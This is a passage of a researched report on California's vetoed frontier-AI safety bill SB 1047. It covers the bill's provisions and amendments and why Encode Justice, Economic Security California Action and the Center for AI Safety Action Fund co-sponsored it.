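# Why Encode Justice and Economic Security California co-sponsored SB 1047 with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund

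## What SB 1047 would have done and what a bill sponsor does in California

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill meant to keep the largest AI models from causing or enabling disasters, such as attacks with biological weapons or cyberattacks on power grids. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the Legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

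Three outside organizations sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. An action fund is legally separate and may lobby far more than an ordinary charity. Economic Security California Action, which some records list under slightly different names, campaigns against concentrated corporate power. Encode Justice, which later shortened its name to Encode, is a youth-led AI advocacy group founded by Sneha Revanur. Only the Center for AI Safety Action Fund began with catastrophic AI risk as its main concern.

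### Authors and sponsors

In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the legislator whose name it carries. In California, that legislator is called the author, and the sponsor is the person or group that brought the author the idea or language for the bill, as the lobbyist Chris Micheli (2024) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*. According to the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms*, a sponsor "develops a measure and advocates its passage".

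A group with a proposal first has to find a legislator willing to carry it. Whether the group brings an idea or a complete draft, the Office of Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's lawyers, drafts the bill and every amendment. As the bill's sponsor, the group then writes talking points, sends witnesses to committee hearings, lobbies members and collects letters of support. In KQED's 2015 investigation *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*, the former Capitol lobbyist Shaudi Falamaki Fulp called a sponsor "a partner along the way" and said that the most powerful players also hire lawyers, pollsters and public relations firms.

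The bill author's staff do much of the same work as the sponsor. According to Micheli, they prepare the committee papers, seek their own supporters, deal with the opposition and talk to the leadership. This makes it hard to credit any one line of a bill or vote to a sponsor.

KQED found that neither house requires legislators to name a bill's sponsor or describe what the sponsor did. Legislators volunteer the names on a background form, and committee staff copy them into their analyses. Lobbying reports show which bills a group worked on but not what kind of work it did. Some offices had become reluctant to use the label. An earlier newspaper investigation put the share of sponsored bills at 39 percent in 2007–08, and KQED counted 15 percent in 2013–14, a drop that a legislative chief of staff attributed to the press coverage. Wiener's office, by contrast, publicly named all three sponsors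 of SB 1047 from the start.

A sponsor may help a bill pass. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, found that 40 percent of California bills introduced from 1993 to 2014 had outside sponsors, as did more than 60 percent of those that became law. Sponsored bills were still more likely to pass when she compared bills that were alike in other measured respects, although groups may choose bills that already have good prospects.

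### Which models and which harms

The bill's duties fell on developers of "covered models". Under the enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed and sent to the governor, a new model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, the usual measure of the computing power that goes into a model) and the developer estimated that this computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The definition also covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency, a state body, could change the computing thresholds by regulation, but not the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation.

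These thresholds were high in early 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that a system at the 10^26 threshold would be substantially more powerful than any that existed then.

The developer had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following if a covered model caused it or materially enabled it:

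- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
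- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

A developer would not have been responsible for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or for harm caused by other software if the model had not materially contributed to it. Biased hiring tools, deepfakes and job losses all lay outside the definition, even though Encode Justice had started with algorithmic bias and Economic Security California Action usually worked on market power.

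### What developers would have had to do

Before training began, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol would have set out how the developer planned to test for critical harm, how those tests allowed for later modifications to the model, and when the developer would order a shutdown. It would have had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the Attorney General on request.

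The shutdown duty covered only the training runs, models and copies that the developer controlled. Many people who worked with openly released models had feared a built-in kill switch. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the bill's June hearing, stated explicitly that models people download would not have one.

Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, record test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, add safeguards, and make sure as far as possible that people could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. Developers would assess their own models and would not need government approval before release, a point the bill's supporters stressed on their campaign website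 in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*

SB 1047 would have required each developer to undergo an independent audit every year from 2026, have a senior executive sign an annual statement of compliance, and report any safety incident within 72 hours. One such incident would be the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model produces). Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

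SB 1047 would have let employees take concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and barred developers from stopping them or retaliating. The bill counted contractors, unpaid advisers on critical harm and corporate officers as employees. It also protected warnings about models below the covered threshold if the employee had reasonable cause to believe the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies would also have had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

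The Attorney General would have enforced the bill and could have sued for damages, an injunction or a civil penalty. The main penalty would have applied when a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. It could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how both compared with the practice of companies building similar models.

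The bill would also have set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud-computing cluster for researchers, startups and community groups. Earlier versions required developers and cloud operators to publish uniform prices and forbade unlawful price discrimination, but these rules were not in the enrolled text.

### From outline to veto

SB 1047 began as an outline, SB 294, which Senator Scott Wiener published in September 2023. SB 294 was an "intent bill", which states what the Legislature means to do and cannot go through the normal process at that point in the year. According to his office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, the outline already included safety testing, disclosure to the state, liability for foreseeable harm, checks on cloud customers and CalCompute. The announcement credited the Alignment Research Center,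 an AI safety nonprofit, as one of the groups consulted. It did not mention any of the three later sponsors, so it does not show when each of them became involved.

The dates below come from the enrolled text, the committee's analysis and two bill trackers, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* and FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
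| September 2023 | Wiener publishes the outline bill, SB 294 |
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May | The Senate passes the bill |
| 5 June | First of the June amendments |
| 18 June | The Assembly privacy committee hears the bill; amended text follows on 20 June |
| 3 July | Further amended text |
| 19 and 22 August | The August amendments |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes the bill |
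| 29 August | The Senate concurs, approving the Assembly's changes |
| 9 September | The bill reaches the governor |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |

The duties attached to the list of harms changed a good deal over these months, though the list itself hardly did. Under the spring version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes, a developer who could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in a model would make a "positive safety determination" and certify it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. Most of the safeguards applied only to developers who could not make that determination. The spring version also set no minimum cost for covered models and included those that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, so a small company with an unusually efficient model might have fallen under it.

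By the June hearing, the bill included the $100 million floor and no longer included the performance test. The privacy committee's amendments then removed the "limited duty exemption", which had replaced the positive safety determination, so that every developer of a covered model would have to follow the safety rules. The amendments also placed the Frontier Model Division under a new board, let the division update the computing thresholds from 2027, and required third-party audits from 2028. The committee's staff considered the result "a strong framework for effective oversight" but thought it still needed work on enforcement and whistleblowers.

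After criticism from industry, Wiener accepted another round of changes in August that narrowed the June version in several respects. The changes eliminated the Frontier Model Division. The Government Operations Agency would write the rules instead, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, and developers would deal with the Attorney General. The changes also removed the threat of perjury charges and the Attorney General's express power to seek the deletion of a model, though a court could still grant an injunction or other relief. They added the $10 million floor for fine-tuners and based penalties on the cost of computing power alone, rather than on every development cost except labor.

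The change in legal standard may have mattered most. The June version required a developer's protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final August text required the company to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing one. The new standard concerned the developer's conduct rather than a promise about how the model would turn out, and it was close to the one California's ordinary negligence law already applies. A developer that tested seriously and still missed a danger would have had a better defense under the final text.

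Some requirements became stricter between June and the final vote. Annual audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, and developers would have to publish their redacted protocols, whereas the June version had required them to file copies with the division. The sponsors asked Newsom to sign the August version, which had weaker regulation overall than the June version but stronger disclosure requirements.

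### Three questions about the coalition

The Senate Judiciary Committee counted dozens of AI bills before the Legislature that spring. Many were closer to the usual work of Encode Justice, a youth group that began by working on algorithmic bias, or of Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against corporate power. Why did the two groups choose a bill about catastrophes, and why did the Center for AI Safety Action Fund want them as co-sponsors?

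The word "sponsor" also doesn't show what each group contributed. A committee analysis lists a group that wrote the bill the same way as one that only lent its name and a witness. Evidence of each group's role has to come from the bill's provisions and from what the groups said and did during the campaign.

Both houses passed the bill but the governor vetoed it, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the alliance worked. A better test is whether Encode Justice and Economic Security California brought in organizations, legislators or voters that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, known for its warnings about AI catastrophe, would not have reached by itself.

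## The Center for AI Safety Action Fund: technical expertise and its political limits

The Center for AI Safety created its Action Fund in 2023, the year before Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), so it can lobby more freely than the Center, a 501(c)(3) charity. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said the Center set it up partly because policymakers, including Wiener, were asking for help. He was speaking on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast debate held while the Legislature was still amending the bill.

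The Action Fund started small. In 2023 it had about $719,000 in revenue, about $139,000 in spending and two employees, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, a profile based on tax filings. Its executive director is now Varun Krovi, a former chief of staff on Capitol Hill, according to the fund's *Action Fund Team*. Calvin, who explained the bill in interviews during the campaign, later moved to Encode, another of the sponsors, and was speaking for it by October 2025 in Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025).

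Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, runs the Center itself. During the campaign he also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported that the Center received money from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and many regard AI as a threat to human survival. Open Philanthropy's support for the Center does not show who paid for the lobbying, because groups like the Action Fund do not have to disclose their donors publicly.

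### What the Action Fund wanted from the bill

Calvin told The Cognitive Revolution that he used GPT-4 daily and disliked unnecessary regulation. He worried about a very powerful model escaping human control, and increasingly about people using AI for biological attacks or attacks on critical infrastructure. He said companies were under heavy commercial pressure to release models quickly, so the government should not leave safety testing to their discretion. He also wanted a bill that session, because legislation takes a long time and AI was improving fast.

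SB 1047 was milder than many of the Action Fund's allies wanted. In August 2024, Calvin told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit aligned with effective altruism, that many people in the AI safety community wanted licenses for developers, government testing of models, or strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. The bill included none of these. Calvin thought its duty of reasonable care suited a danger nobody could measure yet, because a company whose tests found nothing and whose model did no harm would have little to fear.

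Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Calvin, objected that the bill would cost money even if the risks were imaginary. Calvin compared the expense to house insurance and put it at a single-digit percentage of the cost of training a model. The Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, based this informal estimate on conversations with people who knew the work involved.

Calvin also called deepfakes, racial bias in government systems and the future of work important, but said SB 1047 was about catastrophic risks from the largest models. The bill therefore covered the Action Fund's own subject, while Encode Justice had to look to other bills for protection against algorithmic bias.

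### Scientific backing and technical advice

The Center made its best-known contribution in 2023, before the bill existed, when it published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quoted the whole sentence in their analysis for the April 2024 hearing to help make the case that regulation was urgent. They noted that the signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

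The statement did not commit its signers to any particular law, and they split over SB 1047. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and the Action Fund probably helped bring them to the campaign, since both had signed the statement. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill. Goldman reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this kind of regulation premature in June 2024. Anthropic became more favorable only after the bill was amended.

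It is harder to tell how much of the text came from the Action Fund. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that "we" had put "technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's outline, but he had just named all three sponsors and may have meant all of them. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said the sponsors gave technical advice and commented on the bill's language, while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account of the campaign relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits the Center with "some much-needed technical expertise" but presents this as a guess.

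Calvin's defense of the thresholds better illustrates the Action Fund's technical expertise. The threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the largest models with public estimates had used about 10^25, and that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used roughly a hundred times more computing power than the last. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore cover the next generation, which he expected in 2025. Tests had given fairly good evidence that existing models were not extremely dangerous, but nobody could yet say that about the next generation.

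The $100 million floor was meant to limit the bill to projects expensive enough for a state law to influence. Calvin argued that if someone could build a dangerous model for $10,000, it would spread regardless of what California law required. He conceded that some dangerous models would fall below the floor, an objection Governor Newsom later gave as one of his reasons for vetoing the bill.

The sponsors could also draw on outside specialists. Wiener brought Chris Painter to the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 18 June 2024 to answer technical questions. Painter was from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic.

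### The lobbyist and the June hearing

Lea-Ann Tratten, of the firm Tratten-Price, represented the Action Fund in Sacramento. According to CalMatters' *Lea-Ann Tratten*, which lists her appearances at legislative hearings, she spoke for the fund on SB 1047 on 23 April and 18 June 2024. She had also represented the Consumer Attorneys of California, the trial lawyers' association, in 2018, and she spoke for that group on another bill on 23 April. That experience would have been useful on a bill that dealt with negligence and penalties.

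Anita Chabria wrote in a 2025 *Los Angeles Times* column that Encode had hired Tratten in 2024. CalMatters lists no appearance by her for Encode, but it records only whom lobbyists spoke for, not who hired them. Encode may have paid for some of her work, or the column may have treated a lobbyist for the joint campaign as Encode's own. The list also omits her fees and what any sponsor spent on lobbying in 2024. The Action Fund spent about $139,000 in total in 2023, so it cannot have spent much on lobbying before 2024. In July 2025 Tratten spoke for the Secure AI Project on the successor bill, SB 53, which the Action Fund did not sponsor.

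At the June hearing, Tratten only gave her name and registered the Action Fund's support. The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) shows that the committee allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each. Wiener gave the supporters' places to Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice, who was 19, and Ari Kagan, who represented Economic Security California Action and had founded an AI startup.

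Apart from the sponsors, two organizations spoke in full support of the bill: the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety group, and SEIU, a large labor union. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took a "support if amended" position. Eleven business associations spoke against the bill, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, though two of them would have dropped their opposition if Wiener had accepted their amendments. Many of these groups had been lobbying the Legislature for years. The Action Fund had hired an experienced lobbyist but lacked their long relationships with legislators.

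### The effective altruism criticism

Some opponents attacked the bill's backers rather than its contents. Garry Tan, chief executive of the startup incubator Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of supporting organizations with links to effective altruism (EA), some of them funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The post, which Goldman quoted in July 2024, suggested that support for the bill came from one small movement with an unusual preoccupation.

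This was partly true of the Center, which took money from Open Philanthropy, but less true of Economic Security California Action. Astral Codex Ten described the latter as "a generic progressive nonprofit" outside the AI safety camp, to which the blog's author says he belongs. Critics also accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest because he owned shares in an AI company. According to the same post, he gave up about $20 million of equity in response.

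Supporters answered that worry about AI extended well beyond effective altruism. Wiener told the Assembly committee that some of the inventors of modern AI supported the legislation. Hinton's and Bengio's support made it difficult to dismiss the danger as one movement's obsession, but scientists had not reached a consensus. According to Calvin, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called many of the risks science fiction. The prominent researchers Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li also opposed the bill.

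The other reply was that leading developers had already made voluntary safety commitments, first at the White House and again at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Kagan told the committee that Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised in Seoul to do much of what SB 1047 would require. Calvin described the bill to 80,000 Hours as a way to turn such commitments into law. Similarly, in remarks that Goldman quoted, Hendrycks said that most companies were already doing safety testing, but that a future administration could rescind Biden's executive order. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

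This was the stronger reply, because a legislator could accept it without believing that AI might cause human extinction. It also made it harder for companies to claim that testing was impossible. But companies that had promised to run tests had not agreed to pay penalties if those tests proved inadequate. In June, the Chamber of Commerce objected mainly to liability for what other people did with a model and to duties it considered unclear or unworkable.

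Other critics did not object to the sponsors' motives. Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, agreed with Calvin on many points when they debated on The Cognitive Revolution, but he objected to creating a central regulator for a technology with as many uses as electricity. He argued that industries that feared competition from AI would use such an agency to slow it down, and that the Chinese government would ignore California's rules. Knowing how AI models work could not settle these arguments, because they were about how governments behave.

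The August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state office that Ball had criticized. Anthropic had also doubted that California could give a new regulator enough money and technical staff, and Calvin told 80,000 Hours that there were "some fair points there". He said the state's budget deficit was another reason for the change.

### How the three sponsors came together

In both interviews, Calvin said that Wiener published his outline bill in 2023, looked for organizations to help turn it into detailed legislation, and approached the Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Calvin did not say that the Action Fund had looked for partners or chosen the other two groups. On this evidence, Wiener assembled the coalition.

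The exact order of events is less clear. Calvin also said that Wiener's inquiries were one reason for creating the Action Fund, which dates from the same year as the outline, so Wiener and the Center may have been in contact before he published the outline in September.

We can infer why the Action Fund would have welcomed partners. It was new and had a tiny staff. It describes its work today as bringing together lawmakers, business leaders, security experts and engineers, which is different from organizing members who can call their representatives. With Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action as co-sponsors, the campaign could put a teenager and a startup founder in front of a committee, and opponents had more trouble portraying the bill as the project of a single movement. The choice of witnesses in June fits this explanation, although Wiener may have had other reasons for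 it.

Astral Codex Ten takes a similar view of the AI safety camp's weakness. It says the wealthy investors who opposed SB 1047 won because they had spent decades building political influence, longer than its own side had existed. The post also suggests that the coalition began as a bargain, saying that "apparently someone made some kind of deal" to combine the safety groups' proposals with Economic Security California Action's idea for CalCompute, the public computing cluster.

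The author offers no evidence for such a deal, and the dates make it doubtful. CalCompute was already in the outline Wiener published in September 2023, and according to Calvin, Wiener approached the sponsors only after that. Either the deal came before the outline, or CalCompute was Wiener's own reason for inviting a group that worked on market power.

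## Economic Security California Action: public computing and market power

Economic Security California Action had a background in economic policy when it co-sponsored SB 1047. Its parent, the Economic Security Project, is a national group that promotes guaranteed income (regular cash payments that people can spend as they choose) and campaigns against monopolies. The California group is affiliated with the project's advocacy arm, Economic Security Project Action, which makes grants, supports research and runs issue campaigns.

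Teri Olle directed the California group during the campaign. According to the podcast episode *Will Newsom Veto the AI Safety Bill?*, she began her career as a lawyer and then worked on state and local efforts to ban toxic chemicals and pesticides, reduce hunger and get more women into politics.

### Why a safety bill suited an anti-monopoly group

Economic Security California Action announced its sponsorship on 8 February 2024, the day after Wiener introduced the bill. Its release, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), focused on CalCompute, the public computing cluster, in the headline and first sentence. The release discussed safety testing later, while Wiener's own announcement began with safety.

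Olle argued that advanced AI costs so much to develop that people with promising ideas in science or medicine cannot get the tools to pursue them. That left the field to a handful of companies, which she expected to seek market dominance. If the state offered computing power, other people could develop AI to serve the public. She presented this as a safeguard against corporations using their power as they had in the past.

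The safety rules also fitted the group's aims because they applied only to developers of the largest models, and so would burden some of the companies whose power the group wanted to check. After large technology companies and their investors opposed the bill, Olle said in a June statement from Economic Security Project Action (2024) that they were using "their monopoly power and massive budgets" to sway legislators. She added that the history of the internet and social media showed the industry would not regulate itself. Her argument was based on distrust of large companies and did not depend on predicting what future AI models might be able to do.

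The statement that Economic Security California Action (2024) issued in May, when the Senate passed the bill, covered both CalCompute and the safety rules. The June statement did not mention CalCompute. After the veto, Olle's statement in Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) mostly concerned the lost safety rules and the industry's political influence. The emphasis probably changed because opponents were attacking the safety rules, while CalCompute had few critics. The group defended the whole bill, not just the part closest to its usual work.

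### What CalCompute would have provided

University researchers had already fallen far behind companies in computing power. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the bill's April hearing, quoted a Washington Post report on the gap. Meta was aiming to acquire 350,000 specialized chips for AI, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. In 2022, industry produced 32 significant machine learning models and academics produced three. The report also quoted Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher who later opposed SB 1047, as saying that the public sector lagged significantly behind industry in resources and talent.

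CalCompute was supposed to give researchers outside the big companies access to computing power. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) called for "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", which suggests that the state would have had its own machines. Buying researchers time on commercial clouds would have sent more public money to the companies that already dominated the market. CalCompute would also have had staff to run it and to train and support its users.

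Senator Scott Wiener's office named startups, researchers and community groups as users of the cluster, but they would not have had an automatic right to computing time. The cluster's planners would have worked out how to choose projects and what resources each would get.

Giving more people the computing power to train powerful models could have worked against the rest of the bill, because more people might then produce dangerous ones. The podcast that interviewed Olle asked whether people really wanted more computing power. To address this risk, the bill made research into safe and secure deployment a primary focus of CalCompute, along with "fostering equitable innovation". It also required the planners to devise a way to judge which uses were appropriate and what harm they might cause. A company that trained a covered model on the cluster would have had the same safety duties as any other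 developer.

### Who would plan it and pay for it

Under the spring version, the California Department of Technology would have commissioned consultants to plan the cluster. The consultants would have included representatives of national laboratories, public universities, and professional associations or private companies with a stake in the project. They would first have studied the existing cloud industry, including the dominant providers and their computing power and prices, and then recommended how large a role CalCompute should play.

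Some of the consultants' other work would have had little to do with startups. They would have assessed the computing power and expertise California could call on in a security, health or natural disaster emergency. They would also have studied state spending on training technology workers at public universities and colleges, and whether CalCompute would affect the government's ability to keep technical staff. The department would have reported to the Legislature every year.

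The bill as introduced set aside no money for any of this. The department could use whatever the annual state budget provided and could accept private donations, grants and local funds.

The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but objected to private donations for CalCompute. In comments quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it warned that the money would probably come from the large technology companies that SB 1047 was meant to regulate. CalCompute and later efforts to regulate those companies might then depend on them. The institute recommended limits on donors' influence and a preference for public money. The committee's staff had a similar concern and suggested that Wiener add transparency and accountability measures to keep the industry from taking over the project. The institute, an AI safety group, was making the kind of argument about corporate power that Economic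 Security California Action usually made.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed SB 1047, praised the inclusion of CalCompute. The group gave up little by praising it, because CalCompute put no duties on technology companies. In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast interview, Wiener later called CalCompute one of the bill's two least controversial parts. CalCompute also appealed to some startups. When Wiener introduced the bill, Evan Conrad, founder of the San Francisco Compute Company, welcomed its support for academic research and new companies.

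A public cluster probably could not have done much about market power by itself. Natalie Foster, the Economic Security Project's president and co-founder, wrote in CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI* (2025) that CalCompute would disrupt the technology giants' lock on computing power. She compared it to the Postal Service, a public option alongside private ones. She also said it would complement private providers rather than replace them, which seems more realistic than disrupting their lock. Her closest American example was New York's Empire AI, a $400 million project run through a group of universities. A cluster on that scale could greatly help a laboratory with 68 chips, but it would have much less effect on a company buying 350,000. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could also keep setting their own prices for their other customers.

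### The pricing rule

SB 1047 originally contained a second measure that would have regulated companies directly. A developer that sold access to a covered model would have had to publish a uniform price schedule for a given quality and quantity of service. It would also have been barred from engaging in unlawful discrimination or "noncompetitive activity" in setting prices or granting access.

Operators of large computing clusters would have had the same obligations. The bill defined such a cluster by the speed of its network and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster with that capacity would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for a covered model. Operators could still have offered free or discounted access to public bodies, academic institutions and noncommercial research.

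Economic Security California Action argued for these rules in the committee's analysis. It called AI one of America's most concentrated markets and said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to two of the most expensive things an AI company needs, cloud computing power and large models. The three companies also owned businesses that supplied AI developers and businesses that sold AI products, so they could offer some competitors better prices or terms than others. Small companies they did not own would suffer.

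Suppose two startups rent the same amount of computing power from a cloud company that owns part of one of them. Without a pricing rule, the company could quietly give that startup a discount. A public, uniform price schedule would require it to charge both the same. Discounts for large orders, which would have favored big customers, might still have been legal because the uniform price applied to orders of the same size.

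The group's claim was stronger for cloud computing than for models. The committee cited OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra as examples of leading models, and Google was the only one of these developers among the three companies the group had named. But Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic. Such investments could give a cloud company a reason to favor one customer over another, even when it did not build the customer's model.

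The rule also had weaknesses as competition law. A ban on "unlawful" discrimination adds little if it reaches only conduct that other laws already forbid, so most of the rule's effect would have come from the published price schedule. For developers, the schedule would have applied only to covered models, and no model that large existed when Wiener introduced the bill. Enforcement was also uncertain because, according to the committee's analysis, the Attorney General could obtain remedies only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. That standard fits cases about dangerous models better than cases about startups overpaying for computing power.

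Chamber of Progress argued that SB 1047 would reduce competition. The spring version of the bill treated new models differently from "derivative" models, which developers build by modifying or adding to an existing one. The trade group said this gave special treatment to the largest existing models and everything built on them, and would lead to fewer independent rivals. Wiener replied that the bill would impose new duties on only a handful of developers spending more than $100 million to train a model, and that the vast majority of startups would have none.

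Each side had a point about a different group of companies. SB 1047 would probably have helped startups that bought computing power or used someone else's model more than new companies that wanted to train models as large as Google's. The startups would have gained from transparent prices and had no safety rules to follow, while the new companies would have had to meet the same safety requirements as Google with fewer resources.

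### What survived the amendments

CalCompute reached the governor in a reduced form, and the pricing rule did not reach him at all.

| Version | CalCompute | Pricing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Outline, SB 294, September 2023 | A cluster at California's public universities for researchers and smaller developers | Wiener's announcement mentions none |
| SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | The Department of Technology commissions consultants to create a cluster | Cloud companies and developers of covered models must publish prices and avoid price discrimination |
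| March 2024 | Same plan, with public and private funding allowed | Same rule, with an exception for discounts to public bodies and research |
| Enrolled text, August 2024 | A consortium designs a framework and reports by 1 January 2026, if the state budget pays for it | None |

The enrolled text of SB 1047 required only a plan for CalCompute. If Newsom had signed the bill, a consortium within the Government Operations Agency would have drawn up a framework for the cluster, and the agency would have sent it to the Legislature, which would still have had to decide whether to build anything. Even the framework depended on money in a future budget, at a time when California had a deficit.

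The budget condition partly met the Future of Life Institute's objection. The CalCompute provisions would have had no effect until the Legislature provided public money, so private donations alone could not have started the project.

The introduced and enrolled texts of the bill both contained the same finding that the state should make computing power accessible to academic researchers and startups as well as large companies. But the Legislature dropped the only provision that would have required cloud companies to treat their customers alike.

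Economic Security California Action did not mention the pricing rule in its statements of May, June or September, so those statements do not show why the rule was removed or whether the group fought to keep it. The group remained a sponsor without the rule, apparently because CalCompute and the prospect of legal duties for the largest AI companies were reason enough.

### Did someone make a deal?

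The 2023 outline already included CalCompute, which casts doubt on the deal that Scott Alexander described on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander credited Economic Security California Action with the idea for CalCompute, but the outline points to a different origin. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in 2023 that CalCompute built on Stanford's plan for a National Research Cloud.

Wiener's account does not include a bargain either. He told *Scaling Laws* that people from AI companies and startups had invited him to dinners and salons about AI safety, and that the bill came out of these and later conversations. He published the outline to get feedback and sent it to investors and technology executives, but received very little. He described SB 1047 as largely consistent with the outline.

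The group could still have changed CalCompute after joining. The podcast episode with Olle credits her with "a hand in" it, a weaker claim than Alexander's. The proposal's wording also changed between the two bills. Wiener's 2023 announcement described a cluster for research into safe AI that would also help small businesses. By February 2024, the bill had added "equitable innovation" to CalCompute's purposes, and Wiener was including community groups among its users. Both additions sound like something Economic Security California Action would propose, although others may have suggested them.

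The group is more likely to have asked for the pricing rule. Wiener's announcement of SB 294 described identity checks on cloud customers but no rules on prices. The pricing rule appeared in February 2024, after Wiener had recruited the sponsors, and the committee turned to Economic Security California Action to explain why it was needed. If the group joined in return for something, it may have been this rule, which it then lost.

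But Wiener had his own reasons to propose such a rule. In 2018 he wrote California's net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favoring some online services over others. A ban on favoritism by cloud companies applies much the same idea to AI. He may have added the pricing rule because he already believed in it, and found a sponsor, Economic Security California Action, that agreed with him.

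## Encode Justice: from algorithmic bias to catastrophic risk

Sneha Revanur started Encode Justice in San Jose in July 2020, when she was 15. The group is older than the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and began with a different worry, that courts would use biased software to decide who stayed in jail. Less than four years later, it co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill about biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure.

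Revanur's parents are software engineers, and her older sister works in technology. In *Interview with Sneha Revanur* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2023), she described growing up among people who expected an app or a machine-learning model to solve every social problem.

### The campaign against bail algorithms

In November 2020, Californians voted on Proposition 25, which would have put into effect a 2018 law ending cash bail. Under cash bail, defendants who cannot pay may stay in jail until trial. The law would have replaced payment with a three-tier risk assessment, according to Local News Matters' *Replacing cash bail* (2020). The bail bond industry, which stood to lose its business, had forced the referendum.

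Revanur had read a 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica into a similar algorithm. She told the Bulletin that the algorithm was twice as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants as for white defendants. If California's courts relied on such a tool, its mistakes could keep people in jail who would have done no harm if released.

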